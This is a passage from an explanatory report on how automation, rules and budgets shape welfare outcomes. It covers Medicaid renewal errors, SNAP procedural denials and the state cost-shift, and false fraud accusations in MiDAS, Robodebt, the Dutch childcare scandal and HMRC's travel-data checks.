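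The faulty systems sent one form covering both parent and child, and removed both if no one returned it. Children were especially at risk because their income limits are generally higher than their parents'. The software had enough accurate data to reach the right answer.

Within about three weeks, 30 states had reported the problem. CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover in Medicaid or CHIP, the related insurance programme for children. GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress, later gave lower figures of 29 states and about 420,000 eligible people. Pennsylvania and Nevada each reported more than 100,000 people affected, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

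CMS told states to restore coverage from the date it had ended, so that people could get help with medical bills from the gap. But back-dated coverage can't help a child who missed a hospital visit because her parents thought she was uninsured and cancelled it.

### Free school meals without an application

Direct certification applies the same idea to school lunches. Children whose households receive SNAP qualify for free school meals, so asking their parents to prove a low income again wastes time. The state compares its SNAP list with school enrolment records, using details such as names and dates of birth. When it finds a match, the school tells the parents that their child will get free meals without an application. If the computer matches only one child in a household, the other children there qualify too.

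Congress made direct certification compulsory for SNAP households in a 2004 law that took effect in stages, and later set states a target of matching 95 percent of these children. *Direct Certification in the National School Lunch Program* (Gleason, Tasse and colleagues, 2003) studied districts that had adopted the method voluntarily and found a small increase in the number of children certified for free meals. The increase was probably small because many of these families would have filled in the form anyway.

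The design also limits the harm from errors. If a misspelt surname prevents a match, the parents can still get their child's lunch by applying on paper, provided somebody tells them to apply.

### Choosing whom to pay in Togo

Medicaid and school meals depend on records that poor countries often lack. When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no social registry (a database of households and their living standards). It created Novissi, a programme that people joined by phone and that paid them through mobile money. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they and the charity GiveDirectly helped extend it to rural areas.

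The researchers first used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). Then they surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and linked the answers to each person's phone records. They trained a machine-learning model to identify which patterns of calls, texts and data use tended to go with poverty, and applied it to other subscribers. The programme paid registered people in those cantons if the model predicted that they were living on less than $1.25 a day.

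The researchers estimated the method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest people it would wrongly leave out. It made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the geographic options the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. It made 9 to 35 percent more than methods that require a full social registry, but that comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no registry and surveying the whole country during an emergency was impractical.

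These percentages are relative. If a geographic method missed 60 of the 100 poorest people, a 21 percent improvement would mean missing about 47. In the rural programme, the phone method still missed roughly half the people it was meant to find. People without a phone could not benefit from a better prediction, and people also needed a voter card and had to hear about the programme. The researchers checked whether the model was especially likely to miss women or particular ethnic groups and did not find that it was.

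Later work has made the case for phone data narrower and more precise. In *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023) found that phone records in Afghanistan identified extremely poor households nearly as well as surveys of consumption and wealth, and that combining phone and survey data worked better than using either alone. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone data, a household survey and neighbours' nominations in Bangladesh. The survey was the most accurate, but phone data gave better value in national programmes that had to screen very large numbers of people.

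*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of Novissi in which the payments improved food security and mental health. These gains appeared in survey answers but not in predictions from phone data. A model that can roughly rank people by poverty may therefore be poor at detecting when someone's life gets better or worse, which matters if a government wants to keep using old scores.

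### The reply to the critics

Defenders of automation say it should be compared with how benefit offices work now. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families reports that in early 2026, half of states took more than 30 days to process at least 21.9 percent of new Medicaid applicants, and callers in Oklahoma waited an average of an hour and 18 minutes. Caseworkers can also be biased. In *Deciding to Discipline*, Schram, Soss and colleagues (2009) gave Florida welfare case managers descriptions of imaginary clients who had broken a rule. When a description included a discrediting detail, the managers were more likely to recommend a penalty for Black and Latina clients but not for white ones.

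Automatic renewal, which is AI under De Liban's broad definition, also counts against his claim that nobody has used AI to widen access to benefits on a scale that matches the harm. By October 2023, 55 percent of the people who had kept their Medicaid had been renewed automatically, according to KFF figures in TechTarget's *Study: Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses*. De Liban could fairly answer that many of them would otherwise have kept their coverage by returning a form, and that renewing people who are already insured widens access only modestly.

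Defenders of automation also reply that the well-known disasters were failures of testing. The household error supports this view, because a programmer could have caught it before launch by running one imaginary family like Maria and John's through the system. Once states found the error, they could restore coverage to hundreds of thousands of people.

But the rule was long-standing, and 29 states still got it wrong. Farrell blames years of mistakes by vendors and agencies that lacked the staff to double-check. State officials often struggled to get contractors to change the software, and his team's engineers had to challenge vendors who claimed a change was impossible. CMS also had a strong threat, because states that broke the rule could lose extra federal money. Testing can prevent many of these failures, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that agencies need a reason to test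 and people who know how.

The federal help that Farrell describes has since ended. The Trump administration replaced the Digital Service with DOGE, its cost-cutting technology unit, and Farrell resigned. From January 2027, states that expanded Medicaid must renew coverage for adults in the expansion every six months instead of every year, which will double the number of times a software fault could remove them.

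## The view that rules and budgets do the damage

On a third view, critics and defenders of automation both overestimate how much the software matters. When a state stops a mother's food aid because she missed an interview, it applies a rule that it would also apply with paper files. She needs a different rule, or an office with enough staff to answer when she calls to reschedule. Neither banning the software nor improving it would restore her aid.

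Much of the vocabulary for this view comes from *Administrative Burden*, a 2018 book by the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan. In their terms, people who deal with the state face learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and whether they qualify), compliance costs (forms, documents, interviews and waiting) and psychological costs (stress and stigma). Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians often choose these burdens because making a programme harder to use attracts less attention than cutting it.

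SNAP's rules create a lot of work. A new applicant must file a form, document her income and identity, and complete an interview. She must repeat most of this at recertification, when the state checks whether she still qualifies. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, put the yearly total at about 21 million applications and 17 million recertifications in *Estimates of the Hour Burden of the Collection of Information* (2023). It estimated that interviews alone take state staff about 22 million hours a year.

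### Losing food aid over a missed step

In Los Angeles County, missed interviews led to more SNAP denials in 2018 and 2019 than all other causes combined. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* (Homonoff, 2024) reports that the county approved 43.5 percent of applications, denied 33.7 percent because the applicant had not completed an interview, and found only 6.5 percent ineligible. The county chose the interview time and posted a letter, which might not arrive before the appointment. It denied anyone who had not completed an interview within 30 days, even if they qualified. In Missouri, applicants lost aid because they could not get through to the interview call centre.

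Los Angeles was not unusual. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, describes a study of about a decade of records from one state, which denied 35 percent of new applications and 32 percent of recertifications on procedural grounds. Unrath found that more than half of households new to SNAP in California left within a year, when their first recertification was due, and that most of those that left still seemed to have incomes low enough to qualify.

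Some of these people had probably found work or stopped wanting the aid. Two studies by Homonoff and her colleagues show that others were eligible but didn't get through the application process. In a randomised trial with 65,000 Los Angeles applicants, some received the number of a new call centre where they could do the interview at a time that suited them. Five days after applying, 27 percent of this group had SNAP, compared with 14 percent of the others. The gap was still more than six percentage points at the 30-day deadline and more than two points several months later, after many of the others had reapplied. The county had checked and approved these extra households, so eligible people had been missing out under the usual process. But six points is far less than 33.7 percent, and the trial cannot show how many of the rest would have qualified.

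San Francisco assigned recertification interviews to random dates in the month, but everyone had the same month-end deadline. People with the latest dates had only a few days to reschedule a missed interview or find a document, and they were 20 percent less likely to keep their aid than people with the earliest dates. Those who lost aid for this reason missed out on an average of $550 in the first year.

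Cook, Cox and East (2026) tested the effect of a rule more directly in *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*. Some adults without dependants had to prove that they worked, but people aged 50 and over were exempt, and at times the state waived the requirement for everyone. They compared the age groups across these periods and found that the requirement increased procedural denials. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports an overall denial rate of 65 percent with the requirement and 60 percent without it, and attributes the whole difference to procedural denials.

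None of these studies involved a risk score. Ordinary case-management software probably produced many of the denial letters, but the interview deadline came from a regulation. But the pattern may not hold everywhere. Michigan denied about 259,000 SNAP applications in 2025, and the most common stated reason concerned eligibility, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year* (2026).

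### What the payment error rate leaves out

The 2025 tax and spending law offers a current test of this view because it imposes a large financial cost for one kind of mistake but not another.

To calculate a state's payment error rate, reviewers compare what each household in a sample of SNAP households received with what it should have received. They add up the overpayments and underpayments, ignoring small ones, and divide by the total benefits paid. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026).

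Suppose a household is due $200 a month. If the state pays it $280 or $120, the reviewers record an $80 error. If the state wrongly refuses to pay, they record no payment error. Bauer and Schanzenbach, in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, add that when a state pays an otherwise eligible household after a procedural mistake, the whole payment can count as an error. If a payslip is missing from the file, a caseworker may therefore risk a $200 error by approving the case but no payment error by refusing it.

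States with high error rates could already face financial penalties, but the federal government paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the new law, many states must pay a share. The bands in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026). The last column applies them to a state that pays out $1.5 billion a year in benefits, about as much as Missouri.

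| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost on $1.5 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $75 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $150 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $225 million |

Missouri's error rate was 8.7 percent, so it could owe $150 million. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that this is more than the combined budgets of several state prisons. Nine states had rates below 6 percent. The charge is due to begin in October 2027, but states with rates of at least 13.33 percent get more time, so Alaska, at over 23 percent, would start paying later than Missouri. Bauer and Schanzenbach show that the margin of error in each state's rate is large compared with the width of the bands that set the charge, so a state can move up or down a band by chance, without its caseworkers getting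 any better or worse.

On December 6, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would delay the increase in states' share of SNAP costs until fiscal 2030, according to Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that the conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay.

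A separate measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, covers mistakes in refusing or ending aid. It does not affect the share of benefit costs a state pays. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81 percent for fiscal 2024, ranging from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. The measure also counts faulty procedures, unclear notices and late action, so these are not rates of wrongful denial. A state that correctly refuses a well-paid applicant but sends her a confusing letter has made an error. Still, the national rate rose from 23 percent in 2016 to about 45 percent in 2023, according to USDA data. That rise came before states began buying AI to prepare for the new charge.

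### Two ways to get below 6 percent

A hypothetical state pays 1,000 households $200 a month each and makes $21,200 in payment errors. Half of those errors come from 100 complicated cases, such as families with several part-time jobs. Of these households, 60 qualify for SNAP and 40 don't. The state could refuse all 100, or it could check each file properly, remove the 40 and pay the other 60 the right amount. The table assumes that the average payment stays at $200.

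| Monthly result | No change | Refuse all 100 | Check all 100 properly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Households paid | 1,000 | 900 | 960 |
| Benefits paid | $200,000 | $180,000 | $192,000 |
| Payment errors | $21,200 | $10,600 | $10,600 |
| Payment error rate | 10.6% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| State's share of benefits | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Eligible households refused | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Either change saves the state $30,000 a month. Refusing everyone costs the 60 eligible families a total of $12,000 a month, which the payment error rate doesn't include. Proper checking gives a slightly lower error rate, but it takes skilled staff, and the same law raised the states' share of SNAP's administrative costs from about half to 75 percent in October 2026. If the state demands two more documents in every complicated case, some eligible families will fail to return them and be refused, without anyone ordering caseworkers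 to refuse them.

Some states have done well on both measures. Of the nine states with payment error rates below 6 percent in fiscal 2025, seven had a lower-than-average Case and Procedural Error Rate the year before. South Dakota had the lowest rate in the country on both. Utah did well only on payment errors, with a payment error rate below 6 percent but a Case and Procedural Error Rate of 67.15 percent.

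Supporters of the charge expect more states to improve their casework. Boozman, the Republican chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee, argues that states have brought their error rates below 6 percent before and are working harder now that they have "skin in the game". Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, points out that payment errors affect low-income households most. An underpaid family has less to eat, and an overpaid one may have to repay money it has already spent.

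Early signs suggest that many states are also adding paperwork. Lawmakers in 35 states introduced roughly 100 bills in 2026 in response to the law's SNAP changes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*. Bills in nine states would require citizens to document their citizenship or be checked against a federal immigration database, and several of these bills have passed. The think tank opposes the cost shift, but it fairly points out that lawmakers proposed many of the bills without evidence that they would reduce payment errors.

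Arizona has had the steepest fall. NCCP (2026), a child poverty research centre, reports that 205,000 fewer children there were receiving SNAP by April 2026, a drop of 55 percent. Particle.news' *Arizona’s Rapid SNAP Rollout Under Trump Law Triggers Sharp Enrollment Drop*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, links the state's decline to extra paperwork checks, early enforcement of the new work rules and the loss of about 400 state workers. Because these changes came close together, the enrolment figures can't be used to measure how much the threat of a charge contributed, but they do show that a state can shrink its rolls very quickly by changing its rules and cutting its staff.

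### The software states are buying

The charge has also created a market for SNAP tools. SAS, a data and AI company, promotes its SNAP product by pointing to states' "looming budget crisis", and one of its staff says such tools have gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". Rebecca Plevin investigated these purchases for Proof News in November 2026, and Blake's account of her findings covers four states.

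| State | Purchase | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which checks cases before approval | $150,000 in potential errors from 17,500 reviews in three months |
| Nevada | SAS software, about $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments found in its first two months |
| West Virginia | The same SAS software, nearly $900,000 | Full operation expected by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning, $4 million approved | None yet |

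Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say the software helps caseworkers and does not replace them. Nevada adds that the software has caused no mistaken denials or delays, while Michigan has not published how often the software flags cases wrongly. The published results also focus on money and don't show how many underpaid families received more, or how many people lost aid after a flag and later proved they qualified.

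Michigan's figures suggest that MiCARA will not solve the state's problem soon. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the state's payment error rate was 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025 and that the state could owe $300 million. At a 10 percent share, $300 million implies about $3 billion a year in benefits, so the state would have to eliminate roughly $117 million in yearly errors to get below 6 percent. At its current pace, MiCARA would catch about $7 million a year, even if every error it found would otherwise have continued for a full year. It may find much more once it reads every case, as the state plans. Otherwise Michigan will have to improve its casework in other ways or tighten its rules.

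The way the charge is calculated also influences which cases the software checks. David Knezek, the Michigan health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that one- and two-person households make the most errors, but larger households account for the biggest errors in dollars, States Newsroom reports. Since the payment error rate is based on dollars, a state has good reason to focus on large households, many of which include children. Knezek also said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are honest mistakes.

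### The critics' reply

Critics of automation can accept nearly all of this and still object to the software because it makes harsh rules cheaper to enforce. Knezek said his staff could manually review only a relatively small number of cases, whereas the AI tool could scan every one. Suppose a manual review costs $20 and a software check costs 50 cents. MiCARA finds an average of about $8.60 in potential errors per case, so an agency that wanted to save money would not review every file by hand, but it would run the software on all of them.

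When software flags a case, it can create work for the family as well as the agency. The caseworker may ask for another payslip, and a mother with two irregular jobs may need a morning off work to get it. If she misses the deadline, the caseworker closes the case. Officials can then truthfully say that a person made the decision, and the state will record a procedural denial with no sign that the software prompted it. Axios cites Allison Buffett, a health policy analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, as saying that states are already giving AI some of the extra work created by stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks.

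Software does not always do what the law requires, either. The policy was already right when children lost Medicaid in the 2023 household error, so changing it would not have helped them.

People who blame the rules have a good answer on SNAP. The software looks for payment errors because Congress decided to charge states for them. If Congress also charged states for wrongful denials, agencies would have a reason to buy software that searched refused applications for people who qualified.

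### Telling the two views apart

A simple before-and-after comparison would not settle the dispute, because the new work requirements, the threatened charge and the software have arrived almost together. Comparing states that bought AI with states that didn't would be a little better, but states with the most to lose from the charge are more likely both to buy software and to tighten their rules. Indiana allowed an easier comparison because it automated its welfare offices in some counties before others, under one set of state rules.

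A randomised trial would be more convincing. Michigan could run MiCARA on every application but show caseworkers its flags on only half, chosen at random. If the rate of procedural denials were the same in both halves, the flags would not be causing them. If it were 34 percent where caseworkers saw the flags and 30 percent where they didn't, the flags would be adding four denials per hundred applications. Researchers would then need to find out how many of the denied families were eligible, for instance by helping a sample to reapply.

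If the farm bill passes, states will keep their software but face less financial pressure for two years. If procedural denials then fell, that would suggest the charge had been driving them, particularly if they fell most in the states that had expected to pay the most. If denials stayed high, the cause could be either the software or the work requirements, and only a trial like Michigan's could separate them.

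The two explanations may also depend on each other. A flag might lead to a quick correction in South Dakota, which has nothing to pay, but to a demand for more documents in Missouri. Running the same trial in both kinds of state would test this. Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, told Axios that states should try such systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which would be an inexpensive way to start.

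## Fraud accusations and benefit debts: how often are they wrong?

A false accusation of fraud can cost a family far more than a wrongful denial of benefits, because the agency also reclaims money the family has already spent, adds a penalty and may take both out of later wages and tax refunds. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands all pursued large numbers of people this way and later admitted they had been wrong about many of them. It is still hard to say how many. Even in Michigan, which reopened more than 60,000 cases, the number depends on which cases one counts and what one calls a mistake.

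### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a debt

Michigan had reasons to look harder for fraud. The state's Auditor General estimated that mistakes and fraud at the unemployment office had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency also owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. MiDAS was meant to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Charette lists three aims for it in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*: to pay only people who qualified, handle claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff.

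The system went live in October 2013. According to claimants who later sued, until August 2015 it could take a case from the first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without any staff member looking at it. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out their account.

MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with what employers had reported. If the two didn't match, it flagged the claim, which triggered a questionnaire. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. She had ten days to answer, and the form did not explain why the agency suspected her. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, as did failing to respond. Claimants often failed to respond because the questionnaires went to online accounts and MiDAS looked back over six years of claims.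 Someone who had found a job in 2011 had little reason to log in to her unemployment account in 2014.

The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of four times the amount. Kohl points out in *Automated Stategraft* that a person who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 before interest. (The legislature has since cut the maximum penalty to 100 percent.) If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

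The 2018 ruling repeats allegations that no court had yet tested. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court reviewed the evidence for the four remaining claimants. It found that the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices naming the employer and the period in dispute, months or years before they lost any money. Those four, at least, had more warning than the original complaint suggests.

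A timely protest did not always help. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes Grant Bauserman, who drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. In June 2015, with his protest unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. After concluding that he had been eligible all along, it declared its findings void in September 2015 and returned the money.

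Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The legislature took $10 million from it that year to help balance the budget. This income gave officials little financial reason to question a sudden rise in fraud, though it doesn't prove that they wanted false accusations.

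### Income averaging

Many of the mismatches came from income averaging, which MiDAS used because employers often reported wages by the quarter and claimants reported theirs by the week.

Suppose a worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven. Averaged over the whole quarter, her earnings are $600 a week, so she appears to have hidden $4,200 in those seven weeks. If her benefit was $350 a week and the agency decided that she was entitled to none of it, she would have to repay $2,450 and pay a penalty of $9,800. The total of $12,250 would be more than the $7,800 she earned that quarter.

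The average is wrong in all 13 weeks, too low while she was working and too high afterwards. The method works especially badly for unemployment claims, because claimants have usually just had a large change in pay.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72 percent of one group of reversals to averaging. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice by then, so the agency dropped these cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. Bridge Michigan reported that a settlement earlier that year had also required the state to stop averaging.

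Claimants could also get into trouble by averaging their own pay. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while drawing benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and the figures did not match. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

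If a quarterly total shows that someone received both wages and benefits in the same quarter, the agency has a fair reason to ask for their payslips. Michigan instead treated the average as evidence of fraud.

### What the 93 percent counts

The best-known figure about MiDAS is a 93 percent error rate. It comes from the first of three reviews, which each covered a different group of cases.

| Body and date | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
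|---|---|---:|
| Unemployment Insurance Agency, December 2016 | 22,427 that the computer had decided alone | 20,965 (93%) |
| Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Talent Investment Agency, August 2017 | 62,784 of both kinds, none appealed | 43,928 (70%) |

The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, gave a total for the whole period, so the rows overlap. Accounts differ over who carried out the first review. FOX 17 (2016) credits the unemployment agency, while Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) says the agency worked with the US Department of Labor. The claimants in the federal lawsuit credited the Auditor General, but this is doubtful because the agency's May 2017 statement describes the work as part of its continuing review. The confusion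 may come from a separate audit in early 2016, which found the computer wrong in more than 90 percent of appealed cases, according to WDET's *Levin* (2016).

The final review is the best guide to the system as a whole. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85 percent of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44 percent of 22,589 findings that also involved an investigator. The investigators may not be the reason for this gap. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the total at 43,928 reversals. The first review's 93 percent reversal rate was accurate for the cases it covered, but the state reversed only about 74 percent of the computer-only cases that review left out, assuming the first and last reviews sorted cases in the same way.

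The familiar figure of 40,000 falsely accused people is probably somewhat high. In May 2017, the agency said it was reviewing roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, including some whose fraud findings it later confirmed. By August, the count had risen to 62,784 cases and 49,910 people. Some people had more than one case, and if the reversals were spread evenly, they affected about 35,000 people.

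A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversals the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A claimant who misunderstood a question about holiday pay might be one example. However, the agency's claim is hard to reconcile with the May figures. In the staff-assisted cases reviewed by then, most reversals were due to averaging, and without weekly wages the agency could not know whether there had been an overpayment. It established that there was none in only 5 percent of those reversals, and for many of the others nobody knows whether the claimant was overpaid.

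The false findings had consequences well beyond the bills. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. The $21 million refund covered money the state had taken, but not resulting expenses such as late fees and court costs. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people did not come until 2024, more than eight years after the first claims.

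### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same shortcut over a longer period. Between 2015 and 2019, it spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, because benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight.

A student might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then stop work and claim benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes her 13 truthful reports of no income look false. The government would ask her to explain the difference, and if she could not produce payslips that might be several years old, it would calculate a debt from the average. This method was even cruder than Michigan's, which averaged pay over a quarter, because pay has more time to change over a full year.

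In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund 470,000 debts. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Australia's attorney-general repeats in LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for 'crude and cruel' scheme*. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the law.

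New evidence from the commission led to a second settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved A$475 million on June 23, 2026, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new money. That is an average of A$3,800 each. The claimants' lawyers expect to start making payments before the end of 2026, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

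How often Robodebt was wrong depends on whether we count only incorrect notices or every debt without a legal basis. Charette, writing while the scheme was still running, reported that more than 20 percent of recipients had received a notice in error or for much more than they owed. But no debt based on averaging alone had a legal basis, because an average could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Some people with such debts probably did owe money, but the government had not established which ones or how much.

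### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. It learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, then gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why each family had scored highly.

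The worst damage came from what officials did after a high score, which did not by itself create a debt. They could stop payments while they investigated, and if they found a fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, they could reclaim the whole year's benefit. If a mother received €12,000 towards nursery fees but could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share, the tax office could demand all €12,000. Poorer parents received larger subsidies, so they faced larger debts.

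Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, and they did not need a risk score to do this. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but this total is a poor guide to how many false positives the model produced. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

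The scandal partly supports the view that rules cause most of the harm. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed at most a few hundred euros. But the model still influenced which families officials investigated, and it made foreign nationals more likely to be selected.

### Why a good test can be wrong about most people it flags

In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, 2 percent were fraudulent and 73 percent of the flags were false, even without averaging or a bias against foreigners. Suppose an agency uses the same test, which catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims, on 100,000 claims of which only 1 percent are fraudulent. The test flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims, so about 85 percent of the 5,850 people flagged are innocent.

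In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds the test catches, and *f* the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table keeps *s* at 90 percent and changes the other two.

| Fraudulent claims | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
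|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 5% | 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 10% | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |

A second check can greatly reduce false accusations. If another test with the same accuracy were applied to the 5,850 flagged claims, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 810 fraudulent claims and about 250 honest ones would still be flagged. But if the second test used the same averaged wages, it would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

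The 85 percent in the first row matches Michigan's reversal rate for computer-only cases only by coincidence. MiDAS used a faulty method, and fixing it would have removed many false findings even though fraud was rare.

The calculation also shows why two sides can quote very different error rates for the same system. An agency can correctly say that it wrongly flagged only 5 percent of honest claimants, while its critics correctly say that 85 percent of its accusations were false.

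### Britain's travel records

A recent British case provides real figures for both rates. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of them not poor. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some don't tell HMRC. In 2024, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which looked for people who, according to flight records, appeared to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

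The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and judged 2,245 of the claimants ineligible. The other 1,938 were eligible or had payroll records showing that they still worked in Britain. So 46 percent of the matches were wrong, even though the Home Office wrongly matched only about 1 percent of eligible claimants, assuming that nearly everyone it did not match was eligible.

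During this pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, those staff were not available. HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. As in the pilot, it stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It also asked the family for proof of residence. For trips to most European countries, it sent a 14-page form with 73 questions.

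By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later confirmed that 59 percent were eligible and 38 percent were not, with the rest still undecided in April 2026. Some claimants had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the flight data showed no return. Others had never left. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a mother who missed her flight because she was in hospital with sepsis, although the data recorded her as having taken it.

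HMRC reacted much faster than Michigan had. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, it stopped opening enquiries, let people confirm their eligibility by phone, and began checking payroll records again. The payroll check alone restored payments to 5,327 families. Most of them would probably have kept their payments if HMRC had run the check first. About 7 percent of the eligible claimants, or roughly 1,000 families, still had to wait until 2026 for a decision.

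HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend a payment. But without a reliable check before the suspension, the data match largely determined whose payments stopped. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys in the match, and gives people at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

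### What a fair error rate would have to include

Agencies have a reasonable case for checking claims in this way. HMRC estimated that its scheme would save £366 million over five years and that the scheme and some smaller checks would together return about £14 for every £1 spent. Its alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time, which would mean forms for millions of honest people. The National Audit Office criticised the expansion but urged HMRC to keep trying new methods. Weak checks are also expensive. Bridge Michigan reports that a later audit estimated Michigan's unemployment agency had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or might have been.

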